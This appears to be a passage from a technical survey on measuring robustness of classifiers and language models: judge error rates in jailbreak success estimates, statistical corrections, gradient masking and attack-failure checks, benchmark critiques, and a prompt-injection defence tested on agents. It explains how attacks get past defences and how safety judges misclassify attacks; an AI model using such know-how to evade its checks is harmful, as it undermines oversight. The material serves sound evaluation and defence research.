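Judges' error rates do differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a successful attack, an error that was rare on other models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses exam questions instead of attacks to show how far a correction can go wrong when it applies the same error rates to different models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind,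 and a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval more than 100 points wide, because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

### What tests of judges have found

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare judges with human labels on attack outputs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), *GuidedBench* (2025) and *DoubtProbe* (2026) report high agreement for strong general-purpose models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four specialised safety judges do little better than chance. The table also includes results from Timm and colleagues and from Mu. Mu's best judge, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately.

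| Study | Hand-labelled responses | Result against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* | 100, about half successful | GPT-4 agreed on 88%; one older judge had an FPR of 23%, and another missed 74% of successes |
| *GuidedBench* | 700, chosen at random | Three models agreed with each of two experts on 88.5% to 97.1% |
| *DoubtProbe* | 50 per attack type | GPT-4o agreed on 98.3% |
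| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 6,642, all flagged by a StrongREJECT judge | Average accuracy below 60% on a balanced subset |
| Timm and colleagues | 600, partly chosen by the judge's verdict | 89.0% agreement; FPR 2.3%; 23.6% of successes missed |
| Mu, first dataset | 400, including refusals | JADES: 92.3% accuracy, FPR 5.8% |
| Mu, second dataset | 330, without refusals | JADES: 95.2% accuracy, FPR 3.9% |

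Much of the disagreement probably comes from which responses people labelled. Most of the judges that Davis and colleagues tested made fewer errors on flat refusals than on real successes, so a sample with many refusals tends to produce higher agreement. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, raters saw only responses that a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT had flagged as successes, so the sample excluded every failure that this judge had recognised. The low accuracy the paper reports for judges therefore does not apply to attack outputs in general, and its labels cannot be used to estimate how many successes StrongREJECT missed.

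The result still matters because an ASR is made up of flagged responses. The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, which would mean that people confirmed only 22 percent of what StrongREJECT flagged. The printed percentages are reversed, but the paper also notes that responses become rarer as the harm rating rises, which fits the counts. In one comparison, an attack that samples many responses and keeps the most harmful-looking one had the highest ASR before correction and the lowest after it. A vote among judges would not have solved the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

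Overall accuracy can hide the same weakness. In Mu's second dataset, only 73 of 330 responses were real successes, so a judge that labeled every response a failure would be right 78 percent of the time. The JailbreakBench judge reached 85.5 percent accuracy, but only 64.7 percent of the responses it flagged were successes. Mu's ranking also needs some caution, because the same researchers built JADES and the first dataset and may have used the same idea of success in both.

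Timm and colleagues' judge makes the opposite error. It flags a response only if separate scores for compliance, relevance and harmful content all pass a threshold, so it raises few false alarms but misses many successes. The misses affect their main result, a count of "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on at least 75 percent of the goals in a domain. If the error rates in the table held for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98 percent of goals to reach an expected score of 75 percent. The count is therefore probably too low, as Timm and colleagues acknowledge. They also argue that the errors are similar enough across models that the comparison between them is still valid. But their labelled sample came from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only Gemini is among the four models in the headline comparison. For the other three, they have to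 assume that the judge behaves as it did on earlier models.

### Labelling a sample by hand

Testers can measure the judge's errors on their own data instead of borrowing a figure from another study. A workable procedure is as follows.

1. Write down the success criterion and have two people label the same responses independently. If they often disagree, clarify the rules before continuing.
2. For each system and each type of attack, draw a random sample of responses. Label them without looking at the judge's verdicts.
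3. Calculate the judge's TPR and FPR separately for each combination of system and attack, and correct each rate with its own figures.
4. Carry the uncertainty through to the result by simulation. Resample the attack goals with replacement and recalculate the observed ASR. Draw a new TPR and FPR at random, with a spread that reflects the number of hand labels behind each. Apply the formula, repeat 10,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results.
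5. Publish the raw rate, the corrected rate, the interval, the TPR and FPR, and the number of hand labels.

The simulation follows *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used it to correct a model's comparisons of scientific reviews. Where that study resampled whole papers, attack testers should resample whole goals, because attempts at the same goal tend to have similar results.

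Random sampling in the second step is wasteful when successes are rare. Testers can instead label equal numbers of flagged and unflagged responses, provided they weight the results by group size. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses. People label 200 from each group and find 120 successes among the flagged responses and four among the others. Without weighting, the sample gives an FPR of 29 percent and a TPR of 97 percent. Scaling the results to the full groups gives 600 successes among the flagged responses and 180 among the rest. The FPR is then about 4 percent, the TPR is 77 percent and the true success rate is 7.8 percent.

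### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

The Rogan–Gladen formula starts from the judge's rate and removes the errors. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced for studies with a few true measurements and many machine predictions, can be read the other way round. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. For attack results the estimate is

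a = h + λ · (j_all − j_sample).

Here h is the success rate that people find in a random sample, j_all is the judge's rate on all responses, and j_sample is its rate on the sample. If the judge flags a smaller share of the sample than of the whole set, the sample probably contains too few successes, and the formula raises the estimate. The weight λ scales this correction. The original method uses λ = 1. *PPI++* (2023) chooses λ from the data, and a value near zero means the judge adds almost nothing to the estimate.

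Suppose the judge flags 10 percent of 20,000 responses. People label a random 400 of them and find ten successes, or 2.5 percent, while the judge flags 41 of the same 400, or 10.25 percent. With λ = 1, the estimated success rate is 2.5 + (10 − 10.25) = 2.25 percent. With λ = 0.22, about the best value for the judge in the earlier example, the estimate is 2.4 percent.

The next table compares the methods for that judge, assuming a true rate of 2.4 percent, 100 random hand labels and unlimited machine verdicts. The standard errors are large-sample approximations.

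| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 2.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 1.4 |

At such a low rate, correcting the judge's labels would give a worse estimate than using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive the general condition for when the correction helps. If a judge correctly labels 90 percent of successes and 90 percent of failures, the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone only when the true rate is between about 17 and 83 percent. Using the best λ never does much worse than human labels alone, but it gains little here and would gain more with a better judge.

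Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid when the true success rate changes between the labelled data and the new test, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR do not. This makes it useful when fresh labels are scarce. Prediction-powered inference, by contrast, needs labels from a random sample of the responses under study, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the judge must not have been tuned on those labels. Fresh labels are the safer choice for a new system or a new type of attack, since the judge's error rates may have changed too.

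To estimate a best-of-K rate, testers can draw a random sample of goals, have people read all K responses to each, and record whether at least one succeeded. Prediction-powered inference then works as before, with the judge's verdict on each goal in place of its verdict on each response. If reading every response is too much work, people can read only the responses the judge flagged and stop at the first real success for each goal. This removes the judge's false alarms but not its misses, so the resulting rate is a lower bound for the sampled goals.

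## Checking whether the test attacks failed for technical reasons

Testers can judge every attempt correctly and still publish a misleading score if technical problems kept the attacks from working. A software bug, too few search steps or a quirk of the model can lower the attack success rate without making the model safer. Most methods for finding such faults come from research on image classifiers, where better attacks repeatedly disproved robustness claims.

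### Gradient masking

Most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient in small steps, each of which should increase the model's error. Gradient masking makes this search fail but leaves the model vulnerable.

A toy model takes a single input x between 0 and 1. It gives answer B a score equal to x, and answers B if the score is at least 0.5 and A otherwise. At x = 0.42, it answers A. The score has a slope of 1, so a gradient attack increases x until it reaches 0.5. The smallest change that makes the model answer B is 0.08, so if changes are limited to 0.05, the model is robust at this input.

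Suppose a developer now adds a defence that rounds the input to the nearest tenth. The score becomes a step function, equal to 0.4 for inputs from 0.35 up to 0.45, where it jumps to 0.5. At 0.42 the slope is zero, so the gradient attack has no direction to follow and leaves the input unchanged, however large the limit. But an input of 0.45 now rounds up to 0.5 and gets the answer B, so the smallest alteration that works has shrunk from 0.08 to 0.03, which is inside the limit. The defence has made the model less robust at this input, but a tester who relied on the gradient attack would conclude that it had made the model more robust.

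An attacker can get around the flat step in several ways. One is to ignore the gradient and guess at random. The permitted range runs from 0.37 to 0.47, and one fifth of it produces the answer B, so ten random guesses have an 89 percent chance of finding B. Random guessing works far less well on an image with thousands of pixel values, and practical gradient-free attacks use the model's outputs to guide the search. The attacker can also apply the rounding when computing the model's answer but leave it out when computing the gradient, which restores the slope of 1. This technique is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). In a transfer attack, the attacker finds an alteration that works on a similar model without the defence and then tries it on the defended one.

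Developers often mask gradients by accident. Randomness inside a model makes its gradients noisy, and some network components saturate, which shrinks the gradient almost to zero.

### Basic checks and a success curve

Carlini and colleagues list several conditions that a properly working attack must meet. Raising the limit on the size of alterations can never make the attack less successful, because every alteration allowed under the smaller limit is still allowed. With no limit, the attack should succeed on every image, since it can replace the image with a picture of something else. An attack that uses gradients should not lose to one that doesn't, because an attacker with full access to the model can do everything that an attacker without access can. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step.

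The table applies these checks to invented results for a classifier with ten equally common classes. Each figure is the attack's success rate on images the classifier labeled correctly before the attack.

| Limit ε | Gradient attack | Gradient-free attack | Repaired gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9% | 5% | 14% |
| 4/255 | 17% | 12% | 31% |
| 8/255 | 24% | 29% | 58% |
| 16/255 | 22% | 55% | 86% |
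| 32/255 | 31% | 83% | 99% |
| 128/255 | 41% | 99% | 100% |
| None | 41% | 100% | 100% |

The original gradient attack appears to work properly at perturbation limits up to 4/255. At 8/255 it succeeds less often than the attack that has no access to gradients, which suggests masking. Its success rate then drops from 24 to 22 percent when the limit doubles. Because the images are the same, the attack must be missing alterations it found at the smaller limit. At 128/255 an attacker can turn any image into the same plain grey square. The classifier must give every such square the same answer, so it can be right for only about one class in ten, and a competent attack should succeed at least about 90 percent of the time. The original attack succeeds only 41 percent of the time at this limit, and does no better with no limit at all.

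A tester who ran only the first attack at the usual limit of 8/255 would have reported that 76 percent of the images survived. That figure falls to 42 percent with the repaired attack, and a better attack might lower it further.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining attacks image by image, so that an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. At 8/255, the first two attacks together break between 29 percent of the images, if their successes overlap as much as possible, and 53 percent, if they don't overlap at all. Separate averages do not show how much they overlap. The images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds are the best place to start looking for the fault.

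Testers can also double the number of attack steps. If the success rate rises, the original attack had not run long enough. For image perturbations limited to 8/255, gradient attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues cite a case that took a million gradient steps. Testers should also run the attack on a similar model without the defence. If it fails there too, its failure on the defended model is not evidence that the defence works.

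Failing a check is much more informative than passing one. Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass every check on their list, and they warn against following it mechanically.

### Six indicators of attack failure

Researchers kept making the same mistakes after Carlini and colleagues published this advice in 2019. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) cite a review that found inflated robustness figures for 13 defences published after the guidelines. They attribute the problem partly to a lack of automatic tools and propose six measurements that software can take while a gradient attack runs.

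| Indicator | When it signals a fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient at the input is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty component's gradient, as in BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average among 100 random points very close to the input | Average the loss over the model's randomness or over small random changes |
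| Silent success | The last image the attack tried fails, but an earlier one worked | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss so far is still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the substitute model that the attack used, but not the real one | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
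| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the alteration | Choose a different loss function |

The attack tries to reduce the loss, which is low when the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. For the fourth indicator, "noticeably" means by at least 1 percent of the best loss's total range. Suppose the best loss falls from 5 to 1 over 100 steps, including a fall of 0.2 in the last ten. That last fall is 5 percent of the range (0.2/4), so the attack stopped too early. Pintor and colleagues mention two published defences whose developers had used attacks of only 7 and 10 steps.

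Silent success had not been identified before, though it affected the four most widely used Python libraries for these attacks. All four contained versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack, that returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the model. Testers who used these versions may have counted successful attacks as failures.

Testers save computing time by starting with the first two indicators on a small random sample of images, since an attack without usable gradients is not worth running on the full set. After fixing any problems, they run the attack on all the images and check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. They then apply the remedies and repeat the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and none of these indicators shows why, they remove the limit for a small sample to see whether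 the attack can succeed at all.

Software can repair silent success, but adapting an attack to an unusual defence or finding a better loss function still requires an expert. The indicators cover only known faults in gradient attacks. Pintor and colleagues compare the indicators to software tests, which can find bugs but cannot show that none are left.

### Planting an example for the attack to find

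All of these checks look for indirect signs that an attack failed for technical reasons. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more direct test, which alters the model so that every tested image has at least one adversarial example within the perturbation limit, then checks whether the original attack can find one.

1. Take a correctly functioning copy of the defended model and keep every layer except the last. These layers turn an image into a list of features, and they usually contain whatever makes the defence hard to attack.
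2. Choose a test image. Generate many slightly altered copies well inside the limit ε, and others at a distance of exactly ε.
3. Train a new last layer to answer 0 for the original image and the inner copies, and 1 for the copies at the limit. Continue only if it separates the two groups perfectly. Every copy at the limit is then a known adversarial example.
4. Run the original attack on the new two-class model, starting from the test image, and record whether it finds any input within the limit that gets the answer 1.
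5. Run a random search with about as many tries as the attack had queries.
6. Repeat for other images. The share on which the attack succeeds is its test score.

The random search measures how hard the test is. If random guesses find an adversarial example for 95 percent of the images, a 96 percent success rate is little evidence that the attack works well. If guesses succeed on 5 percent and the attack on 15 percent, the attack is too weak to support any claim about the original model, since it missed 85 percent of the known weaknesses.

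The test score should not be used to correct an ASR the way a judge's true positive rate is, because the planted examples may be easier or harder to find than the model's own weaknesses. An attack that finds half of the planted examples may find more or less than half of those weaknesses.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences, and the original evaluations of 11 failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11. Zimmermann and colleagues found serious problems in the evaluations of the remaining two defences and broke both defences with stronger attacks. The stronger attacks that broke these defences passed the test, so it does separate weak attacks from adequate ones. However, Zimmermann and colleagues describe all 13 evaluations as weak, which would mean that the test missed two. The result also can't be used to estimate how common bad evaluations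 are, because most of the defences in the sample were already known to be flawed.

Three of the 13 defences include a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, and these need two versions of the test. The regular version plants examples that the detector lets through. An attack could pass this version while ignoring the detector, because a detector built for the original task may reject very little in the new one. The inverted version therefore plants examples that the detector rejects and requires the attack to find those. An attack that passes both versions must be taking the detector into account.

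The test works with any kind of attack, including those that use no gradients. Its main restriction is that if the model's last stage is not a simple layer that testers can retrain, they have to build their own version, which may be impossible for some designs.

### Faulty code and unequal budgets

A well-designed attack can still be weak in the version a tester downloads. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the attacks' own developers. It tested them on five CIFAR-10 models and, with fewer implementations, on four models for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute an answer, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. Limiting steps instead would have been unfair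 because some attacks use several passes per step.

Their score for each attack, called optimality, starts from the curve of robust accuracy against the limit ε. A stronger attack leaves less area under that curve. For comparison they construct a best combined attack, which takes the smallest successful alteration that any attack found for each image. Let ρ be the accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ the limit at which the best combined attack brings accuracy to zero, A the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the best combined curve. Then

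optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*).

An attack that never succeeds scores 0, and one that matches the best result on every image scores 1. For example, if ρ = 0.95, ε₀ = 2.5, A = 1.2 and A* = 0.8, the score is 1.175/1.575, or about 0.75. The final ranking averages this score over the models.

APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, was the attack whose two versions scored 90.9 and 26 percent. By default, the weaker implementation restarts its search five times, while the original starts once. Under the shared query budget, the restarts used up the queries before the attack could look for smaller alterations. It might have done much better with more queries, so the 26 percent score reflects the default number of restarts as much as the quality of the attack.

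The original code does not always perform best either. On ImageNet, with a limit on how much each pixel could change, the developers' own APGD scored 39.1 percent and another library's version, which used a different loss function by default, scored 97 percent. Some implementations were faulty and crashed on certain inputs. One version of the BB attack succeeded on only 38 percent of CIFAR-10 images even with no limit on the changes, when a working attack should succeed on all of them.

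*Evaluating the Evaluators*, the follow-up by Cinà and colleagues, discusses what these results mean for certification but adds no experiments. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, and a certificate based on a weak attack implementation could be worthless. Cinà and colleagues advise testers to audit attack code before using it. No single attack matched the best combined result in every case, so there is good reason to run more than one.

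The cap of 2,000 passes works for comparing attacks but not for estimating a model's robustness. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000. To validate a score, a tester should let the attack run until more steps stop helping.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack reduces the risk of bad settings by leaving testers almost nothing to set. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe its four attacks, which run in a fixed order:

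- APGD with cross-entropy, the usual loss function for training classifiers;
- APGD with a loss function that stays the same when the model's output scores are multiplied by a constant, so that a model cannot hide its gradients merely by producing very large scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest alteration that produces a chosen wrong answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that all earlier attacks failed on. The final robust accuracy therefore counts an image as robust only if all four attacks failed on it, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Square Attack gives some protection against gradient masking, and AutoAttack gave lower robustness than the published figure for almost every model that Croce and colleagues examined.

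RobustBench, the public ranking built on AutoAttack, also excludes models that a fixed set of attacks cannot test reliably. It rejects classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that round their inputs, and classifiers that behave randomly. It also rejects models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, because computing gradients through that step is difficult or takes a great deal of computation. Croce and colleagues argue that such features mostly make attacks harder to run without adding much robustness. A high rank is therefore evidence about conventional models, and AutoAttack's result on an excluded design deserves much less trust.

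AutoAttack raises a flag when its result may be unreliable. RobustBench also invites outsiders to attack the listed models by other means, and a separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. For the leading CIFAR-10 model of 2021, that column showed 66.56 percent, while AutoAttack alone gave 66.58 percent. This close agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the model's own developers produced the lower figure by combining AutoAttack with one other attack. The top figure has since risen to 75.28 percent, as listed by VanillaBench for 2026.

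### Are the standard attacks realistic?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that AutoAttack's changes to images at 8/255 are unrealistically strong and that even a simple detector would catch them. Their detector looks for traces of an attack in the frequency patterns of the image or the network's internal features. They calculate the rate of undetected successes by multiplying an attack's success rate by the share of its images that the detector misses.

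On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, AutoAttack succeeded on every image, but only 0.33 percent of its images also escaped a detector that used internal features. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, two older attacks that look for small alterations, also succeeded on every image, but 47 percent of DeepFool's images and 41 percent of Carlini–Wagner's escaped the detector. AutoAttack's images remained detectable when the limit on how much it could change each image was lowered, and they became easier to detect at higher resolutions.

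The contrast is even sharper than these percentages suggest. Lorenz and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine missed attacks with false alarms. If half of the test images were unaltered, the scores imply that the detector flagged about 6 percent of the unaltered images when looking for AutoAttack, but half or more of them when looking for the two older attacks, which it detected no better than chance.

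This is a fair warning to anyone who reads a RobustBench score as a forecast of what real attackers will achieve. It matters less when the score is read as a measure of robust accuracy, which depends on whether *any* alteration within the limit fools the classifier, detectable or not. A classifier with a detector is also a different system, and AutoAttack did not target the detector. Testing the combined system would require an attack aimed at both parts. Because Lorenz and colleagues attacked only undefended networks, their results do not show whether more realistic attacks would change the order of the robust models on the leaderboard.

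AutoAttack assumes full access to the model, which few real attackers have. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet models with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Models that do well against AutoAttack on RobustBench also resisted the black-box attacks better. One of the strongest transfer attacks succeeded 87.39 percent of the time on a standard model and 2.17 percent of the time on a model with a defence from 2020. Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness to full-access attacks can serve as a proxy for robustness to black-box ones.

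Some of that resistance may again be due to weak attacks. Attackers develop transfer attacks on a substitute model, usually a standard one. When Djilani and colleagues used robust models as substitutes, success rates rose by 6.49 percentage points on average. Against the most robust models, one attack's success rate rose from 1.26 to 12.55 percent. The defended models were still much harder to attack, but the lowest success rates were partly due to a poor choice of substitute. The study doesn't address the objection about detectability, because it concerns what attackers know rather than how visible their alterations are.

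### Failed attacks on agents

Attacks on language models and agents can also fail for technical reasons, and testers have fewer standard checks for such failures. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, October 2026) describes a defence against prompt injection, which was tested with several useful precautions. The defence trains an agent to behave as it would without the injected instructions. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, it reduced the share of successful attacks on Google's open model Gemma from 39.5 to 1.0 percent.

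Dhouib and colleagues make sure that the agent has any tool the attacker wants it to use. Otherwise the attack would fail even if the agent tried to obey, and the failure would count in the defence's favour.

The evaluation also measures how often the agent finishes the user's task while under attack. An agent that stops working early gives the attacker fewer opportunities, so its attack success rate (ASR) can be low even if it doesn't resist attacks. The PromptGuard 2 filter cut the ASR on Gemma to 16.1 percent, but the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 64.0 to 42.9 percent. With the new defence, that share rose to 80.5 percent, so the low ASR is not caused by the agent stopping early.

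The results for the undefended model are just as important. On InjecAgent, another collection of injection tests, attacks on undefended Gemma succeeded only 1.0 percent of the time in the basic setting. The defence lowered this to zero, but there were almost no successful attacks to prevent. The fall from 39.5 percent on AgentDojo is far better evidence of the defence's effect.

All of these attacks were static, meaning that nobody had tailored them to the defended model. Dhouib and colleagues also tried PISmith, a tool that improves its injections by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the target's responses. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at exactly zero. In those cases the tool had nothing to learn from because every attempt scored the same, as with the gradient attack on the flat part of the step function.

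Dhouib and colleagues left these failed runs out of their results rather than report them as a success rate of zero for a learning attacker, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". They used PISmith's released code and protocol, and considered changing the protocol to obtain a useful signal to be outside the scope of their paper. They therefore claim robustness only to static attacks and call robustness to attacks optimised against the model an open question.

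## Checking scores computed without attacks

Some robustness scores are computed without attacks, so a badly run attack cannot distort them. But they depend on gradients, confidence values or internal features, which can also mislead. The evidence for these scores usually comes from comparing them with attack results on a few models.

### CLEVER and the steepest slope

CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced, estimates the smallest alteration that changes a classifier's answer. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and answers with the highest. Let g(x) be the winning class's lead over a rival on image x. The rival wins once the lead falls to zero. If the lead never falls by more than L per unit of distance, the attacker has to move the image by at least

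g(x) / L.

If the predicted class leads by 6 and the steepest slope of that lead near the image, L, is 4, no alteration smaller than 6/4 = 1.5 can succeed. This is a proof if L is the true steepest slope, called the local Lipschitz constant. L is too hard to compute for a large network, so CLEVER estimates it.

1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance R of the image, compute the size of the gradient of g at each, and keep the largest.
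2. Repeat this 500 times to get 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, which serves as the estimate of L.
4. Divide the lead by the estimate. If the result exceeds R, report R.

For an attacker who would accept any wrong answer, the score is the smallest result over all other classes. The distribution fitted the largest sampled slopes well on nearly every image tested, but the samples could still have missed a steeper slope.

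Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with two attacks on 11 networks. CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the distance an attack needs, so a score is too high if it exceeds the ℓ2 distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack. This happened on at most 4 percent of images for two of the three ImageNet networks. For the third, Inception-v3, it happened on 15 to 25 percent of images, depending on the target class, though the excess was usually small.

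The average CLEVER score should also not exceed the average alteration an attack needs, but it does in 5 of the 33 ℓ2 comparisons with the Carlini–Wagner attack. In the worst case, a small CIFAR-10 network had an average score of 0.599, while the attack needed an average alteration of 0.262.

Three of the five cases involve a defence called bounded ReLU, which limits how large the outputs of a network's units can grow. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the defence raised CLEVER's average from 1.257 to 3.312 for the hardest target class. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded at a distance of 2.377 without the defence and 2.349 with it. A user of CLEVER would have concluded that the defence more than doubled the safe distance, but the defence gave no added protection against this attack. One plausible reason is that a unit stuck at its limit has a gradient of zero.

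### Goodfellow's staircase and the reply

Goodfellow showed how large such an error can be by placing a rounding step in front of a fragile network. In the toy model from the previous section, answer A leads by 0.08 at x = 0.42 and the slope is 1, so CLEVER correctly gives 0.08. After rounding, the lead is 0.1 and every sampled slope is zero. CLEVER then divides by zero and reports its cap, R, whatever R is, although an alteration of 0.03 is now enough to change the answer.

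To answer the objection that CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. If the ramps take up one ten-millionth of the input range, 512,000 random samples have only about a 5 percent chance of hitting one. The theorem behind CLEVER still holds, so the error comes entirely from the sampling. The true steepest slope is about ten million, which gives a guaranteed distance of about 0.00000001. That distance is correct but too small to be useful.

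Goodfellow adds that numerical rounding inside a computer can flatten gradients without anyone adding a staircase.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can apply BPDA, which leaves the rounding out when computing gradients. The paper reports scores computed this way for 100 ImageNet photographs with two input transformations, coarser colours and JPEG compression. The scores were 19 to 28 percent lower than for the unprotected network, so neither transformation produced the falsely high scores that Goodfellow predicted. However, the paper does not report separate attack distances for the transformed networks, so the experiment does not show whether the new scores are accurate.

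In the toy model with BPDA, the slope is 1 again and the lead is 0.1, so CLEVER gives 0.1, more than three times the true distance of 0.03. BPDA assumes that the transformation hardly changes the input, but rounding to the nearest tenth changes it by up to 0.05. Finer rounding would cause a smaller error.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Goodfellow had already allowed that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if users know what hides the gradients and can remove it. Weng and colleagues add that CLEVER uses the raw scores, which avoids saturation in the final layer, and that its random samples probably reach beyond small flat regions. Neither point helps when whatever hides the gradients is widespread and the designer has not noticed it.

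### GREAT Score's formula

GREAT Score uses no gradients. A generative model produces artificial images of known classes, and the classifier's raw scores become confidence values between 0 and 1. The score for one image is

√(π/2) · max(confidence in the correct class − highest confidence in any other class, 0).

GREAT Score measures the gap between the classifier's outputs for the correct class and the runner-up, then multiplies it by about 1.25. If the outputs are 0.9 and 0.3, the image scores about 0.75. A misclassified image scores zero. The model's GREAT Score is the average across images, 500 of them in the main experiments. Each image needs one pass through the model, which makes the method roughly 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack.

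*GREAT Score* presents this average as a certified lower bound on the average size of the smallest successful ℓ2 alteration, but that cannot hold for every classifier. If a developer multiplies all the raw scores by a large constant before a softmax, a standard function that turns them into probabilities, the model gives the same answers as before, so its robustness does not change. But its confidence in each answer approaches 1, and every correctly classified image scores about 1.25. For the undefended CIFAR-10 network in Weng and colleagues' tests, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded with an average alteration of 0.195, so a lower bound near 1.25 would be false.

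The proof limits how much the average can change when the random numbers fed into the generator change, then wrongly applies that limit to changes in the finished image. The measured averages stayed below the attack distances for all 17 CIFAR-10 models in the study, but all of them have some robustness to AutoAttack, so the score is better treated as an estimate.

### What the tuning shows

The "calibration" in *GREAT Score* makes use of the same sensitivity to scaling by adjusting a temperature, a number that divides the values entering the softmax. A Carlini–Wagner attack first finds a small alteration to each generated image that changes the model's prediction. A search then tries temperatures from 0 to 2 and keeps the one at which ranking the models by score best matches ranking them by the size of these alterations.

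The table gives rank correlations for the 17 models. The Carlini–Wagner row was calculated from the paper's printed scores and average distances, and the other rows are as published.

| Comparison | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score and RobustBench | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| GREAT Score and AutoAttack on generated images | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| GREAT Score and Carlini–Wagner distance | 0.38 | 0.77 |
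| RobustBench and AutoAttack on generated images | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The temperature was chosen on the same 17 models, so the right-hand column measures fit rather than prediction. The rise to 0.90 is slightly stronger evidence than the rise to 0.77, because the search did not optimize for RobustBench directly. But the paper also compares four ways of turning raw scores into confidence values. After tuning, their correlations with RobustBench were −0.50, −0.25, 0.71 and 0.90, and the paper adopts the last.

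To find out how much of the gain is real, testers could choose the conversion and temperature using some of the models, then keep both fixed while ranking the others. A correlation near 0.90 on the held-out models would mean that the tuning generalizes, while a drop to about 0.66 would mean that it mostly fitted these 17 models. Related models should stay in the same group. Four of the 17 come from one paper and three from another, so a random split would separate some of them.

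Even without any tuning, 17 models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. An approximate 95 percent interval runs from 0.7 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.90, and from 0.2 to 0.9 for one of 0.66. Much of the agreement also comes from separating weak models from strong ones. Among the nine models that RobustBench ranks highest, the correlation computed from the printed scores is only 0.62, and this figure matters most to someone choosing between leading models.

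Tuning also makes the score's absolute value almost meaningless. Nine models have tuned scores between 1.199 and 1.216, close to the maximum of 1.25, but their average Carlini–Wagner distances range from 1.285 to 1.943.

The 0.73 in the last row measures agreement between two rankings that both use AutoAttack with the same limit and differ only in the images, which are real test photographs for RobustBench and 500 generated ones for the other. A score that copied the RobustBench order exactly would reach only 0.73 on the generated images, so 0.69 is about as good as one could expect. Part of the disagreement between the two rankings is probably noise, because with 500 images the standard error of a robust accuracy near 87 percent is about 1.5 points, and eight of the models lie within 2.4 points of each other.

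Oddly, the score computed on generated images agrees better with the results of attacks on real photographs than with the results of attacks on generated images. Noise in the smaller sample may explain this. The score may also reflect training methods that the top RobustBench models share. Running AutoAttack on several thousand generated images would help separate the two explanations.

### Five ImageNet models

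*GREAT Score* repeats the comparison on five ImageNet models. The results are simple enough to check by hand.

| Model | RobustBench accuracy | Rank | GREAT Score | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans1 | 38.14% | 1 | 0.504 | 1 | 0 |
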